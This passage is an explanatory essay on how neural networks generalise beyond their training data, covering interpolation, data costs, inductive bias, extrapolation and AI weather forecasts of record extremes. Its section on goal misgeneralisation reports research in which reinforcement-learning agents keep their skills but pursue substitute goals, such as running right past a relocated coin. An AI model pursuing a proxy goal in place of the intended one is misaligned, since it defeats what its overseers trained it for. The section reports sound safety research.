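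Marcus's copying experiment fits Ord's scheme well. Its training set contained only even numbers, so the last binary digit never varied and copying an odd number requires hyperpolation. Copying an even number missing from the training set usually requires only extrapolation. Freeborn describes a later version in which the network copied nearby even numbers correctly and failed on odd ones. The convex hull test can't distinguish the unseen even numbers from the odd ones. Binary strings are the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of the others, so every unseen string is outside the hull.

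Ord's strict definition is less useful for photographs. ImageNet has over a million photographs, each made up of only 150,528 numbers, so with a little noise in every pixel their affine hull is almost certainly the entire space. Nothing would then count as hyperpolation. Ord suggests extending the definition to curved surfaces. For example, mobile phones are located close to the surface of the Earth, so a prediction for a point far above it would be hyperpolation even though the phones surround the planet. Applying this to photographs requires knowing the surface they lie on, which researchers can only estimate.

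Hyperpolation corresponds to one kind of support gap, in which something that varies in use was constant during training. Whether a task requires hyperpolation therefore depends on the training examples. Predicting the next few seconds from one photograph is hyperpolation, since a photograph contains no variation in time. Ord notes that some AI systems do this well, but they have trained on many videos and so have learned from examples how scenes continue. Ord attributed a lack of fundamental creativity in the AI systems of 2024 to weak hyperpolation, citing their apparent failure to produce new science. Later results have made that judgement out of date.

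### What each improvement costs

If closeness to training examples is what matters, the next issue is how much data it takes to have examples close to every new case. Statisticians have a standard answer for smooth functions. Let n be the number of examples, D the number of inputs and s the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. With s = 1, the output can't change faster than some fixed rate as the inputs change. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, give the classical rate, which dates from 1982, at which the average squared error falls:

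n^(−2s/(2s + D)).

No method can guarantee a faster rate for every function with that smoothness.

A simple method shows where the formula comes from when s = 1. It divides the input space into cells of width h and predicts the average training label in each cell. The true outputs within a cell differ by an amount proportional to h, which contributes about h² to the squared error. Since there are about 1/h^D cells, each contains about n × h^D examples, and averaging that many noisy labels leaves a squared error of about 1/(n × h^D). Widening the cells increases the first error and reduces the second, so the total is smallest when the two are about equal, which happens when h is about n^(−1/(2 + D)). The total is then proportional to n^(−2/(2 + D)), which matches the formula.

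The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the squared error.

| Number of inputs (D) | Smoothness s = 1 | Smoothness s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 64 |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 67 million |

Halving the typical size of an error, rather than its square, takes even more data. With s = 1, it takes 16 times as much data for two inputs and 4.2 million times as much for 20. The main reason 20 inputs need so much data is that the examples have to be closer together in 20 directions at once, not that the labels are noisy. Even with perfect labels, halving the squared error for 20 inputs would take 1,024 times as much data.

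Networks can learn from photographs with thousands of pixels, though these figures seem to rule it out, partly because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Nagler and Langer measure this intrinsic dimension by covering the data with small boxes and tracking how many more are needed as the boxes shrink. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the number needed for a curve and quadruples it for a surface, and if it multiplies the number by 2^d, the dimension is d. They prove that suitable deep networks can achieve a rate that depends on d instead of D, apart from a factor that grows slowly with n. At Bonnasse-Gahot's intrinsic dimensions of four and eight, with s = 1, halving the squared error would take 8 and 32 times as much data, respectively.

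Curvature in the data can put new cases outside the convex hull of the training examples, but it does little to stop examples from being close to them. Recording a clock's minute hand more often gives closer examples for every new position, even though the new positions never fall inside the hull. The faster rate also holds if noise moves the data slightly off the low-dimensional surface, until the required accuracy becomes as fine as the noise.

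But the figures of 8 and 32 are optimistic for learning from raw images. Bonnasse-Gahot measured dimensions inside trained networks, which had already learned to discard most of the irrelevant variation, and that learning also took data. The formula also describes only how quickly the error falls and omits constants that can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Even slowly growing factors can matter. Nagler and Langer note that, for s = 1 and ten inputs, one such factor in earlier guarantees made the guaranteed error rise with more data until there were at least ten billion examples. Their own version avoids this, but it assumes that training finds the network that best fits the data, which gradient descent might not do.

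The theorem also shares a limitation with ordinary test sets. It averages the error over the training distribution, so this average can fall steadily while predictions in the gaps between training examples remain poor.

### Learning the parts separately

Networks can also learn from fewer examples if the function breaks down into simpler ones. A function of 20 features, each on or off, has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a learner that treats them as unrelated needs an example of every one. But if the output is a sum of ten terms, each depending on a different pair of features, there are only 40 values to learn, because each pair has four settings. A learner that has found this structure can give the right output for combinations that weren't in its training data.

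Theorists say that such functions have compositional structure. In Nagler and Langer's version, a function consists of layers of smaller functions, each of which uses few inputs or receives inputs of low intrinsic dimension. The rate depends on the hardest of the smaller functions, the one with the highest ratio of dimension to smoothness. If a function of 20 inputs consists of parts that each take two inputs and have smoothness s = 1, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data instead of 2,048 times as much. Errors in early parts pass into later ones and can grow, but for a fixed number of layers this changes the constant but not the rate.

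Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains much of deep learning's success. They cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer may need around ε^(−d) weights to approximate a function of d inputs to an accuracy of ε, while a deep network whose connections match the function's structure needs around d × ε^(−2). For 20 inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10²⁰ weights compared with 2,000. They also prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this kind of structure, because a computer's calculation is equivalent to a circuit of simple gates, each with only a few inputs, and an efficient calculation needs a manageable number of gates.

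Being able to represent a function is different from being able to learn it, as Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, no model of any kind can efficiently learn certain small circuits from examples of their inputs and outputs. The examples may contain enough information to identify the circuit, but finding it would take too long.

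Danhofer and colleagues describe several ways round this. Some compositional functions are easy to learn, such as those in which simple features provide a first approximation and more complex ones improve it step by step. A network's design can supply part of the structure, as when a convolutional network's early layers process only small patches of an image. Training data can also include intermediate results, giving the learner separate examples for each small function so that it can learn them one at a time and combine them. Worked solutions to mathematical problems help language models in a similar way.

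When a task is made up of parts, a network might interpolate within each part and still be right about a combination that is far from every training example. Although this relies on interpolation, it is genuine generalisation by the definition used here, because the answer could not be inferred from nearby examples of the whole task. Elman's network did something like this when it predicted "boy" in a position where only similar words had appeared. The training data must still cover each part, though, and Marcus's even numbers included no examples of copying a final 1.

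### Why rare cases keep appearing

In the real world, a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. Statisticians call this pattern a long tail, and the frequencies of words in a language and of species in a forest follow it. Smooth functions and evenly spread examples are therefore a poor model of the world.

Suppose there are a million types of case, and the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. After 10,000 random examples, about 47 per cent of new cases will be of a type that has not yet appeared. This falls to about 31 per cent after 100,000 examples and 15 per cent after a million, so each tenfold increase in data removes about 16 percentage points. These are density gaps, so more data will eventually close them, but the types still missing tend to be the rarest, and each takes more examples to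 find.

According to an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the chance that the next case is of an unseen type is about equal to the share of examples whose type appeared exactly once. If 1,000 of 10,000 photographs each show a type of face that no other photograph shows, about one new photograph in ten will show a type missing from the sample. The estimate does not cover cases that the sampling process could never produce.

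*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) uses the long tail to explain why fitting the training data exactly can be useful. An example that resembles no other could be a mistake, such as a mislabelled photograph, or it could be the only representative of a rare type that will appear again. The learner can't distinguish the two. Ignoring a mistake does little harm, but a learner that ignores the only example of a rare type will probably get later cases of that type wrong. Each type is rare, but together they can account for a substantial share of new cases. Feldman proves that when the tail is long enough, a learner has to memorise such examples, including some mistakes, to come close to the best possible accuracy.

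Feldman and Zhang tested this idea later the same year by training thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections, then comparing networks trained with and without a particular photograph. They found test photographs that networks were much more likely to classify correctly if the training set included one particular image, often a very similar one. Such interpolation is fragile because the prediction depends on a single example. But Feldman's argument assumes that a learner can infer little about one type from examples of another. If a common rule covers many types, a learner that finds the rule doesn't need a separate example of each.

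Web-scale datasets also contain relatively few examples of many concepts. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on images and captions from the web. These models can sort pictures into categories given only the categories' names, which researchers call zero-shot classification because the models receive no labelled examples made for the task. The team counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. Performance on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency, even when the team controlled for similarity between the training and test images. Apparent success on new categories therefore depended heavily on how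 often those categories had appeared in the training data.

The later paper *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a well-known family of these image-and-caption models, on images containing combinations of objects that never occurred together in the training data. The researchers could predict CLIP's performance from how often each object had appeared separately. CLIP could therefore recombine familiar objects without examples of each combination, which greatly reduces the number of cases that the data must cover. Objects that were rare in the training data remained difficult in new combinations.

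## What does a network do where it has no data?

Recombining familiar parts reduces the number of cases that training data must cover, but some cases still lie outside the data's support. Training examples alone cannot ensure that a network's output is right in those cases, however many there are in the training set.

### Why the training loss cannot decide

Suppose the true relation between an input and its label is y = x², and every training example has an x between −1 and 1. One function equals x² everywhere, while another equals x² between −1 and 1 and something else outside. Both give the same output on every training example, so they have the same training loss. A million more examples from the same range would not distinguish them, and neither would a test set drawn from that range. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only in response to the loss, which favours neither function. The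 choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which comes from its architecture, starting weights, update rule and any penalty added to the loss.

Suppose a network that fits its training examples also has a hidden unit that computes max(0, x − 1), and the network multiplies that unit's output by a weight c. The unit outputs zero on every training example, because all of them have x ≤ 1. The loss is therefore the same for any value of c, and gradient descent never changes c, just as it never changed the weights from the digit that was always zero in Marcus's copying experiment. At x = 3, however, the unit adds 2c to the prediction, so the prediction there depends partly on c's random starting value.

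The argument applies only to models flexible enough to represent both functions. Two exact points fully determine a model that can draw only straight lines, but that restriction is itself a very strong inductive bias. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) proves a version for classifiers with polynomial decision boundaries. If the polynomial's degree is high enough, infinitely many boundaries agree almost exactly inside the convex hull of the training data and differ outside it. Extra parameters allow a model to represent the right boundary outside the hull, but a low training loss doesn't mean the model has learned it. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows that the networks with the lowest possible training loss can include some with arbitrarily large outputs away from the data. Predicting a network's behaviour there requires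 studying why training produces one function that fits the data rather than another.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem does not show

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to imply that a network can do no better than chance where it has no data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers for these two kinds. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds under one combination, about one kind under two, and about neither under the last. Its average error across the four combinations is 50 per cent, the same as for random guessing.

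In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer each proved that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases, every learning algorithm has the same error on cases it has not seen. This holds even for an algorithm that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in its data.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible labelling equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption the training labels provide no evidence about any other label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe it as an "explicit assumption that learning is impossible". It rules out interpolation as firmly as extrapolation, since the calculation is the same whether or not a new input resembles the training examples. Interpolation works well for faces, so the assumption describes the world poorly. The theorem therefore gives no special reason to expect failure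 outside the support. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, it still shows that every algorithm that works from data alone must have some inductive bias.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most one in 512 binary strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, so almost all the datasets in Wolpert's average are patternless. Real datasets can be compressed far more than that. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights. Even networks designed for photographs could learn from tables of airline delays rearranged as images.

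This helps to explain why one kind of network succeeds on many different problems. It does not show what happens outside the support, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the theorem from failures on unusual inputs. A preference for simple functions helps there only if the function simplest for the network is also the true one.

### Straight lines and constants

Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, are hidden units that turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive inputs on unchanged. As the network's input moves further in one direction, each unit eventually stops switching between these two behaviours. Beyond the last switch, the network's output follows a straight line. This is true of every ReLU network, but we can't infer from it how far away the last switch is.

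Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks' predictions became almost linear immediately outside the training range. Along directions from the origin, a straight line always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions. They also proved that, for extremely wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of one over the distance from the origin.

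In the example of x², the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2 at the edge of the training data. A network that keeps this slope predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, but the true value is 9. At x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. The hidden unit described earlier would correct the first error if c happened to be 2, but the prediction at x = 10 would still be 37.

The same bias helps when the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network can then learn the function everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In theory, 2d well-chosen examples are enough for a function of d inputs. In experiments, errors outside the data were much larger, even for linear functions, when some inputs had only negative values in training or when one input never varied. This last case is what Ord calls hyperpolation.

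Changing a network's units changes how it extrapolates. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer network with the same units did not, since repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Another change, *layer normalisation*, has the opposite effect on distant predictions. It rescales the values inside a layer so that they have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Once an input is very large, making it ten times larger hardly alters the rescaled values. Ziomek and colleagues proved that in extremely wide networks, a single layer normalisation step keeps the average output, taken over random starting weights, within fixed limits however far the input is from the data. In their experiments with a sine, a straight line and a quadratic, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with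 layer normalisation soon levelled off. A network that levelled off at the edge value of x² would predict 1 at x = 3, which is further from the true value of 9 than the 5 obtained by continuing the trend.

Levelling off was better for proteins. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. Within the training range, networks with normalisation did little better than those without it, explaining 59 to 60 per cent of the variation against 58 per cent. On the larger proteins, they explained 50 per cent against 31 per cent. Ziomek and colleagues stress that stable predictions need not be correct, and that for some data it would be better to continue the trend.

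Networks tend to behave differently on inputs such as photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, making the inputs progressively less like the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards one constant, often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. For x² with evenly spread examples and squared error, it would be the average label, one third.

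Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the signal from an unfamiliar input, which shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer's weights respond strongly to a limited set of patterns, which familiar inputs tend to contain and unfamiliar ones match less well. As the signal shrinks, the constants that each layer adds come to dominate the output. In trained networks, these constants together produce an output close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

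The findings on lines and constants are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues moved inputs steadily further in one direction, which makes their values larger. A noisy or rotated photograph is also unfamiliar, but its pixel values are not much larger overall than those of an ordinary photograph. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the output of a network with very many input variables may be nearly constant over most of the unfamiliar region until the input values become large.

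A constant output is cautious only if the training objective makes it so. Kang and colleagues gave networks a task with a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is worse than always declining. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore drifted towards declining as the images became less like the training images. An ordinary classifier, which had not learned to decline, kept naming classes and earned much less. The drift has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

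### Building in the right assumption

Networks can extrapolate accurately when their design suits the problem. The best-studied case is finding the shortest route through a graph, a set of points joined by links of given lengths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts with a distance of zero at the source and infinity everywhere else. At each step, for every point, it adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting link and keeps the smallest distance found so far. After k steps, each point's distance is the length of the shortest route from the source that uses at most k links.

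A graph neural network works in a similar way, since each point repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. If the design includes taking the smallest value, the learned part only has to add two numbers, a linear task that ReLU networks can extrapolate. If the design adds up the neighbours' contributions instead, the learned part has to approximate taking the minimum, which is not linear. Xu and colleagues found that both designs could do the task within the range of their training data, but only the first predicted well on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, shapes and link lengths.

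Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, turned this observation into a guarantee. They trained on a few tiny graphs and added a penalty for every non-zero weight. They then counted the non-zero weights that Bellman–Ford needs and proved that no network with fewer can fit the training graphs. A network close to the minimum of the penalised loss must therefore carry out the algorithm, with a proportionally small error, on graphs of any size.

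In practice, they used a related penalty that is easier to optimise. The test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also trained a network on two steps of the algorithm, then ran it three times in a row to calculate six steps on graphs of 1,000 points. The error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it.

This is genuine generalisation, since no nearby training example contains the route through a graph of 1,000 points. But much of the necessary knowledge came from the researchers, who already knew the algorithm and chose a design to match it. Xu and colleagues describe the need for such knowledge as a limitation. They also found that researchers can supply it through the inputs. A network that predicted the motion of bodies under gravity was more accurate for unfamiliar masses and distances when its inputs included the main term of the force law, already calculated.

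Weaker assumptions can extend a prediction a short way. Ordinary regression learns the average output for each input, whereas *distributional regression* learns the whole spread of outputs. That spread can contain information about the function beyond the data if noise is added to the input before the function is applied, but not if noise affects only the output. Suppose the recorded x never exceeds 1, and the output is (x + e)², where e varies between −0.5 and 0.5. At a recorded x of 1, the outputs range up to 2.25, the height of the curve at 1.5. A learner that knows how the noise enters can therefore recover part of the curve beyond x = 1.

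Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to language models in *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*. Their method adds random variation to the numbers that represent the preceding text, and learns during training what kind of variation to add. On artificial languages, it estimated the probabilities of word pairs missing from the training data more accurately than a method that altered whole words at random. This test favoured their method, because the researchers had generated the languages with the same kind of variation that it assumes. They also report gains on real text from outside the training domain.

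With a large language model, a user can supply the assumption in words. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave several models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its values elsewhere. With the same points, naming the correct family of curves in the prompt improved the predictions, and naming a wrong family made them worse.

### How an agent can keep its skill and miss its goal

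When a network chooses actions, gaps in its data can affect its goals as well as its accuracy. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test agents on unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent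 keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the intended goal.

Success rates can hide the failure, because a moved coin is often still on the agent's route. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was less likely to die or get stuck.

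The skill and the goal generalised differently because the training data constrained the skill more tightly. Obstacles varied from level to level, and an agent that handled them badly lost reward, so training strongly favoured a general ability to get past them. "Reach the coin" and "run to the right", however, led to the same actions and the same reward in every training level. The reward was correct throughout, but it was equal for both goals, just as the training loss was equal for the two functions that agreed between −1 and 1. Which goal the agent learned therefore depended on inductive bias, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to acquire substitute goals that depend on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback than the intended one.

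The agent did not have a single clear goal, because its two components had learned different substitutes for the coin. One component chose actions and the other estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent kept running right, straight through it, all 114 times it got there, even though this took it away from the area with the highest estimates.

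Putting the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere, even where no training coin had been. Interpolation between coin positions cannot explain that result. Varying the target's position helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

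The substitute goal also depends on details of the setting. After learning to reach a yellow line, one of Langosco and colleagues' agents chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes, some with one target and others with two targets in succession, and then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. Although training had not required consistent preferences, a single score for each object, like a chess rating, correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of pairs that were not used to calculate the scores.

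Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after training on a second, even when the second lacked those features. If the two targets shared a feature, agents learned less about what was new in the second. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the sequence of training tasks, using a simple model with a few adjustable parameters. Inductive bias can therefore be predictable, although their mazes were far simpler than the settings in which people use AI systems.

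A network can also learn the wrong goal in a density gap, where the training examples that distinguish it from the right goal exist but are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse a maze in which the cheese is usually in one corner. Suppose the total reward in each maze runs from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze in a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average can therefore produce this agent, even though the reward slightly favours going to the cheese.

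Their remedy is to change which mazes the agent trains on. A second program searches for mazes with high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, these are mazes with the cheese far from the corner, so the rare cases become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available mazes. Existing versions of the method were better than ordinary training at preventing goal misgeneralisation, but did not always prevent it.

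The guarantee covers only mazes that the program can generate and for which the reward is correct. If the two goals lead to the same behaviour in every maze available before deployment, the program has no regret to find. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to methods that detect unfamiliar situations and let the agent ask an expert what to do.

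## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond the record?

Weather is one of the best real-world tests of interpolation because researchers know which past weather an AI forecasting model trained on, and conditions outside that record keep occurring.

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves equations for how it will move. The same equations apply even when a place is hotter than it has ever been. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. It then uses each prediction as the next input until the forecast reaches ten days or more ahead. Most of these models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, usually starting from 1979. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based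 models, and the best are at least as accurate on average. As *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out, AI models still rely on physics-based models for training data and starting conditions.

Climate scientists call an event a *grey swan* if it is physically possible but so rare that the record does not contain one. An AI model's training data has no examples of such an event, so how the model forecasts one depends on its inductive bias.

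### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a gap in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an AI model that needs little enough compute to be retrained many times, and trained it from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They then tested it on Category 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. In ERA5, this pressure falls below about 970 hectopascals (hPa) in Category 5 storms and below about 988 hPa in storms of Category 3 or above.

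| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All moments with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed, also about a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only for the Western Pacific | All Western Pacific storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
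| The same, but only for the North Atlantic | All North Atlantic storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The researchers trained five copies of the network on each version of the data, each from different random weights. They ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version for the 20 storms in the global tests. The random removal shows that having less data did not cause the failure.

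The copies trained without strong cyclones could predict a storm's strengthening for about a day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the storm's pressure approached 988 hPa. If the storm was already stronger than any in training when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023, but every forecast from these copies had it weakening at first and staying above 980 hPa for five days. Forecasters relying on them would have expected a much milder storm and had no warning of the error. The copies predicted cyclone tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather about as well as those trained on the complete data, so the usual accuracy measures did not reveal the problem.

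The training data for these copies still included many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but those storms did not help with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two types. Training on tropical cyclones from another ocean was useful because they work in the same way. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, the copies trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as those trained on everything.

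The network trained on the complete data succeeded without accurate cyclone physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push towards a cyclone's low-pressure centre roughly balances the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces. In the network's forecasts, this balance broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main reason for the failure, and that enforcing the balance might not have prevented it.

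The experiment tested one early model on one kind of event. The gap between Category 2 and Category 5 is also large, so the result doesn't show whether a network could extrapolate across a smaller one. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way.

### Dubai's rainfall and translocation

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Yet GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

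*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes *translocation* as an explanation for this apparent extrapolation. A model extrapolates if it predicts the record rainfall from weaker storms around Dubai. In translocation, it learns from similar storms in other regions that were at least as strong. The training data contained many such storms from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with up to 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The researchers therefore call the Dubai storm a regional grey swan. A global grey swan would be stronger than any similar event in the training data, from any region.

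To test the explanation, they trained GraphCast further on altered data from 2008 to 2017. They capped rainfall at 30 millimetres per 12 hours in similar storms outside Dubai and left Dubai's own data unchanged. If GraphCast had relied on Dubai's own storms, the cap should not have lowered its forecast, but the predicted rainfall fell to just over 30 millimetres. The model still predicted the storm's winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

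This is good evidence that GraphCast used distant storms, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. Capping the rainfall made some training examples false, because conditions that had produced 90 millimetres of rain were now paired with only 30. Even a network that had learned the true relation between moisture and rain would have been penalised for using it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous test would require retraining the model from scratch without the stronger storms, which they considered too expensive.

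They also looked at five of the heaviest storms outside the tropics from 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres. But the training data contained even heavier storms of the same type, so the model failed within the range of its examples.

Blurring explains part of it. Networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Training also encourages smoother forecasts, because it penalises a sharp but slightly misplaced peak of rain twice, once where the rain fell and once where the model put it. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in FuXi's training data both times, so its rarity can't explain the difference.

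Whether translocation is a kind of interpolation depends on how the network represents storms. If GraphCast represents similar storms in similar ways wherever they happen, its representation of the Dubai storm lies among those of storms in its training data. Sun and colleagues suggest this but call it speculation. Even so, the network would have learned the general fact that storms of this kind produce rain in much the same way in different places.

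### Record heat, cold and wind

A few storms are too small a sample to answer the question. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same small area and calendar month. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

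Across all weather, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, but for record-breaking weather HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast was made), especially short ones. The AI models underestimated how hot, cold or windy the records were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They also predicted too few records. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues describe something like a soft cap on the AI models' forecasts near the local record. They attribute this to the models interpolating between past weather patterns, whereas physical laws allow HRES to extrapolate.

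Other work suggests that any such cap depends on how a model is trained. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that AIFS's errors hardly grew with the severity of the heat in the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Across several models, the growth in error was more closely related to training methods than to the type of network. In a heatwave examined by *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), AIFS was the only one of three AI models to beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast of the daytime high at every lead time. None of the three did so for the overnight low.

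### Why an ideal forecast can look too low

In October 2026, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) disputed the conclusion that AI models generally have trouble forecasting record-breaking events. Their main objection concerns what the models in the earlier comparison were trained to predict.

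The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny uncertainties about its current state lead to a range of possible futures. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of that range. Suppose that, on many days with similar conditions, the temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The ideal average forecast for each day is then 38°C. If the local record is 40°C, about 16 per cent of the days will break it, with an average temperature of about 41.1°C. On those days the forecast looks 3.1°C too low. On the 2 per cent of days above 42°C, the average is about 42.7°C and the forecast looks 4.7°C too low. The apparent error therefore grows with the margin by which the record is broken, as it did in the AI models, even though no better average forecast was possible.

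Scoring only the days that turned out extreme also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicts record heat every day will score well on the days when records fall, and the false alarms on other days won't count. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. To account for it, Zhang and colleagues also used measures that count false alarms, and HRES still did better than GraphCast. HRES also did better in cases where both had forecast a record.

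Wessel and colleagues found the same weakness in the average of ECMWF's physics-based *ensemble*, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. On record heat, this average had much larger errors than ECMWF's single HRES forecast. Both use physical equations, so a large error on records does not by itself show that a model cannot go beyond its training data.

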